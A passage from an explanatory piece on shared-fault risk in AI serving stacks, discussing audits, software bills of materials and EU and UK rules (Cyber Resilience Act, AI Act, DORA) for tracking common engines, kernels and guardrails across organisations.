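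Neumann and Singh want audits to follow a request through the whole chain and record who controls each step. This would help with correlation across layers, because an auditor could find, for example, that two guardrails from different suppliers both depend on one gateway. It would help less with correlation across deployments unless auditors compared findings between clients, which confidentiality agreements often prevent.

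A software inventory, usually called a software bill of materials (SBOM), lists the packages inside a product. If many organisations kept current inventories, a search for "FlashInfer" and a version number would show within minutes which of them needed a fix. For AI serving, the inventory would also have to cover things that aren't packages, such as the chat template, the tokenizer files, the chip and which guardrails are switched on. Even a complete list would miss copied code, like SGLang's adaptation of vLLM, unless someone had recorded where the code came from.

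From 11 December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, will require makers of software and connected devices to draw up a software inventory (SBOM) that covers at least the packages they chose directly. A product built on vLLM would have to list vLLM, but not necessarily the FlashInfer kernels underneath. Makers must give the list to the authorities on request but don't have to publish it. From 11 September 2026, makers must also report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Volunteers who give software away without a business behind it are largely exempt.

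Neither kind of report would cover an ordinary faulty update that made a guard model approve everything. The EU's AI Act comes closer. Since August 2025, it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But the law defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a filter that failed for a week without known harm would not count. Most operators of open-weight models also don't have to report, because they are not the models' providers. A useful scheme for shared faults would also collect near misses, with the engine, version, chip and model involved, so that someone could notice the same fault in several places.

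Financial regulators have gone furthest in looking at many organisations at once. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, consider whether they depend too heavily on any one supplier, and report major technology incidents. Regulators combine the registers to find suppliers that much of the sector depends on, and can then supervise them directly. They named the first 19 in November 2025, including the large American cloud companies. Britain has had similar rules for critical suppliers since January 2025.

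This approach suits hosted models and remote guardrails, which customers pay for under a contract. It works poorly for free software, because a bank that downloads vLLM signs no contract, and the register of suppliers has no place for it. More detailed rules under the same law do require firms to track the open-source libraries that their important services use. But each firm keeps its own records, so a regulator would have to request and combine them to find out how many banks run the same engine. It could also ask which of those banks run their guard models on it.
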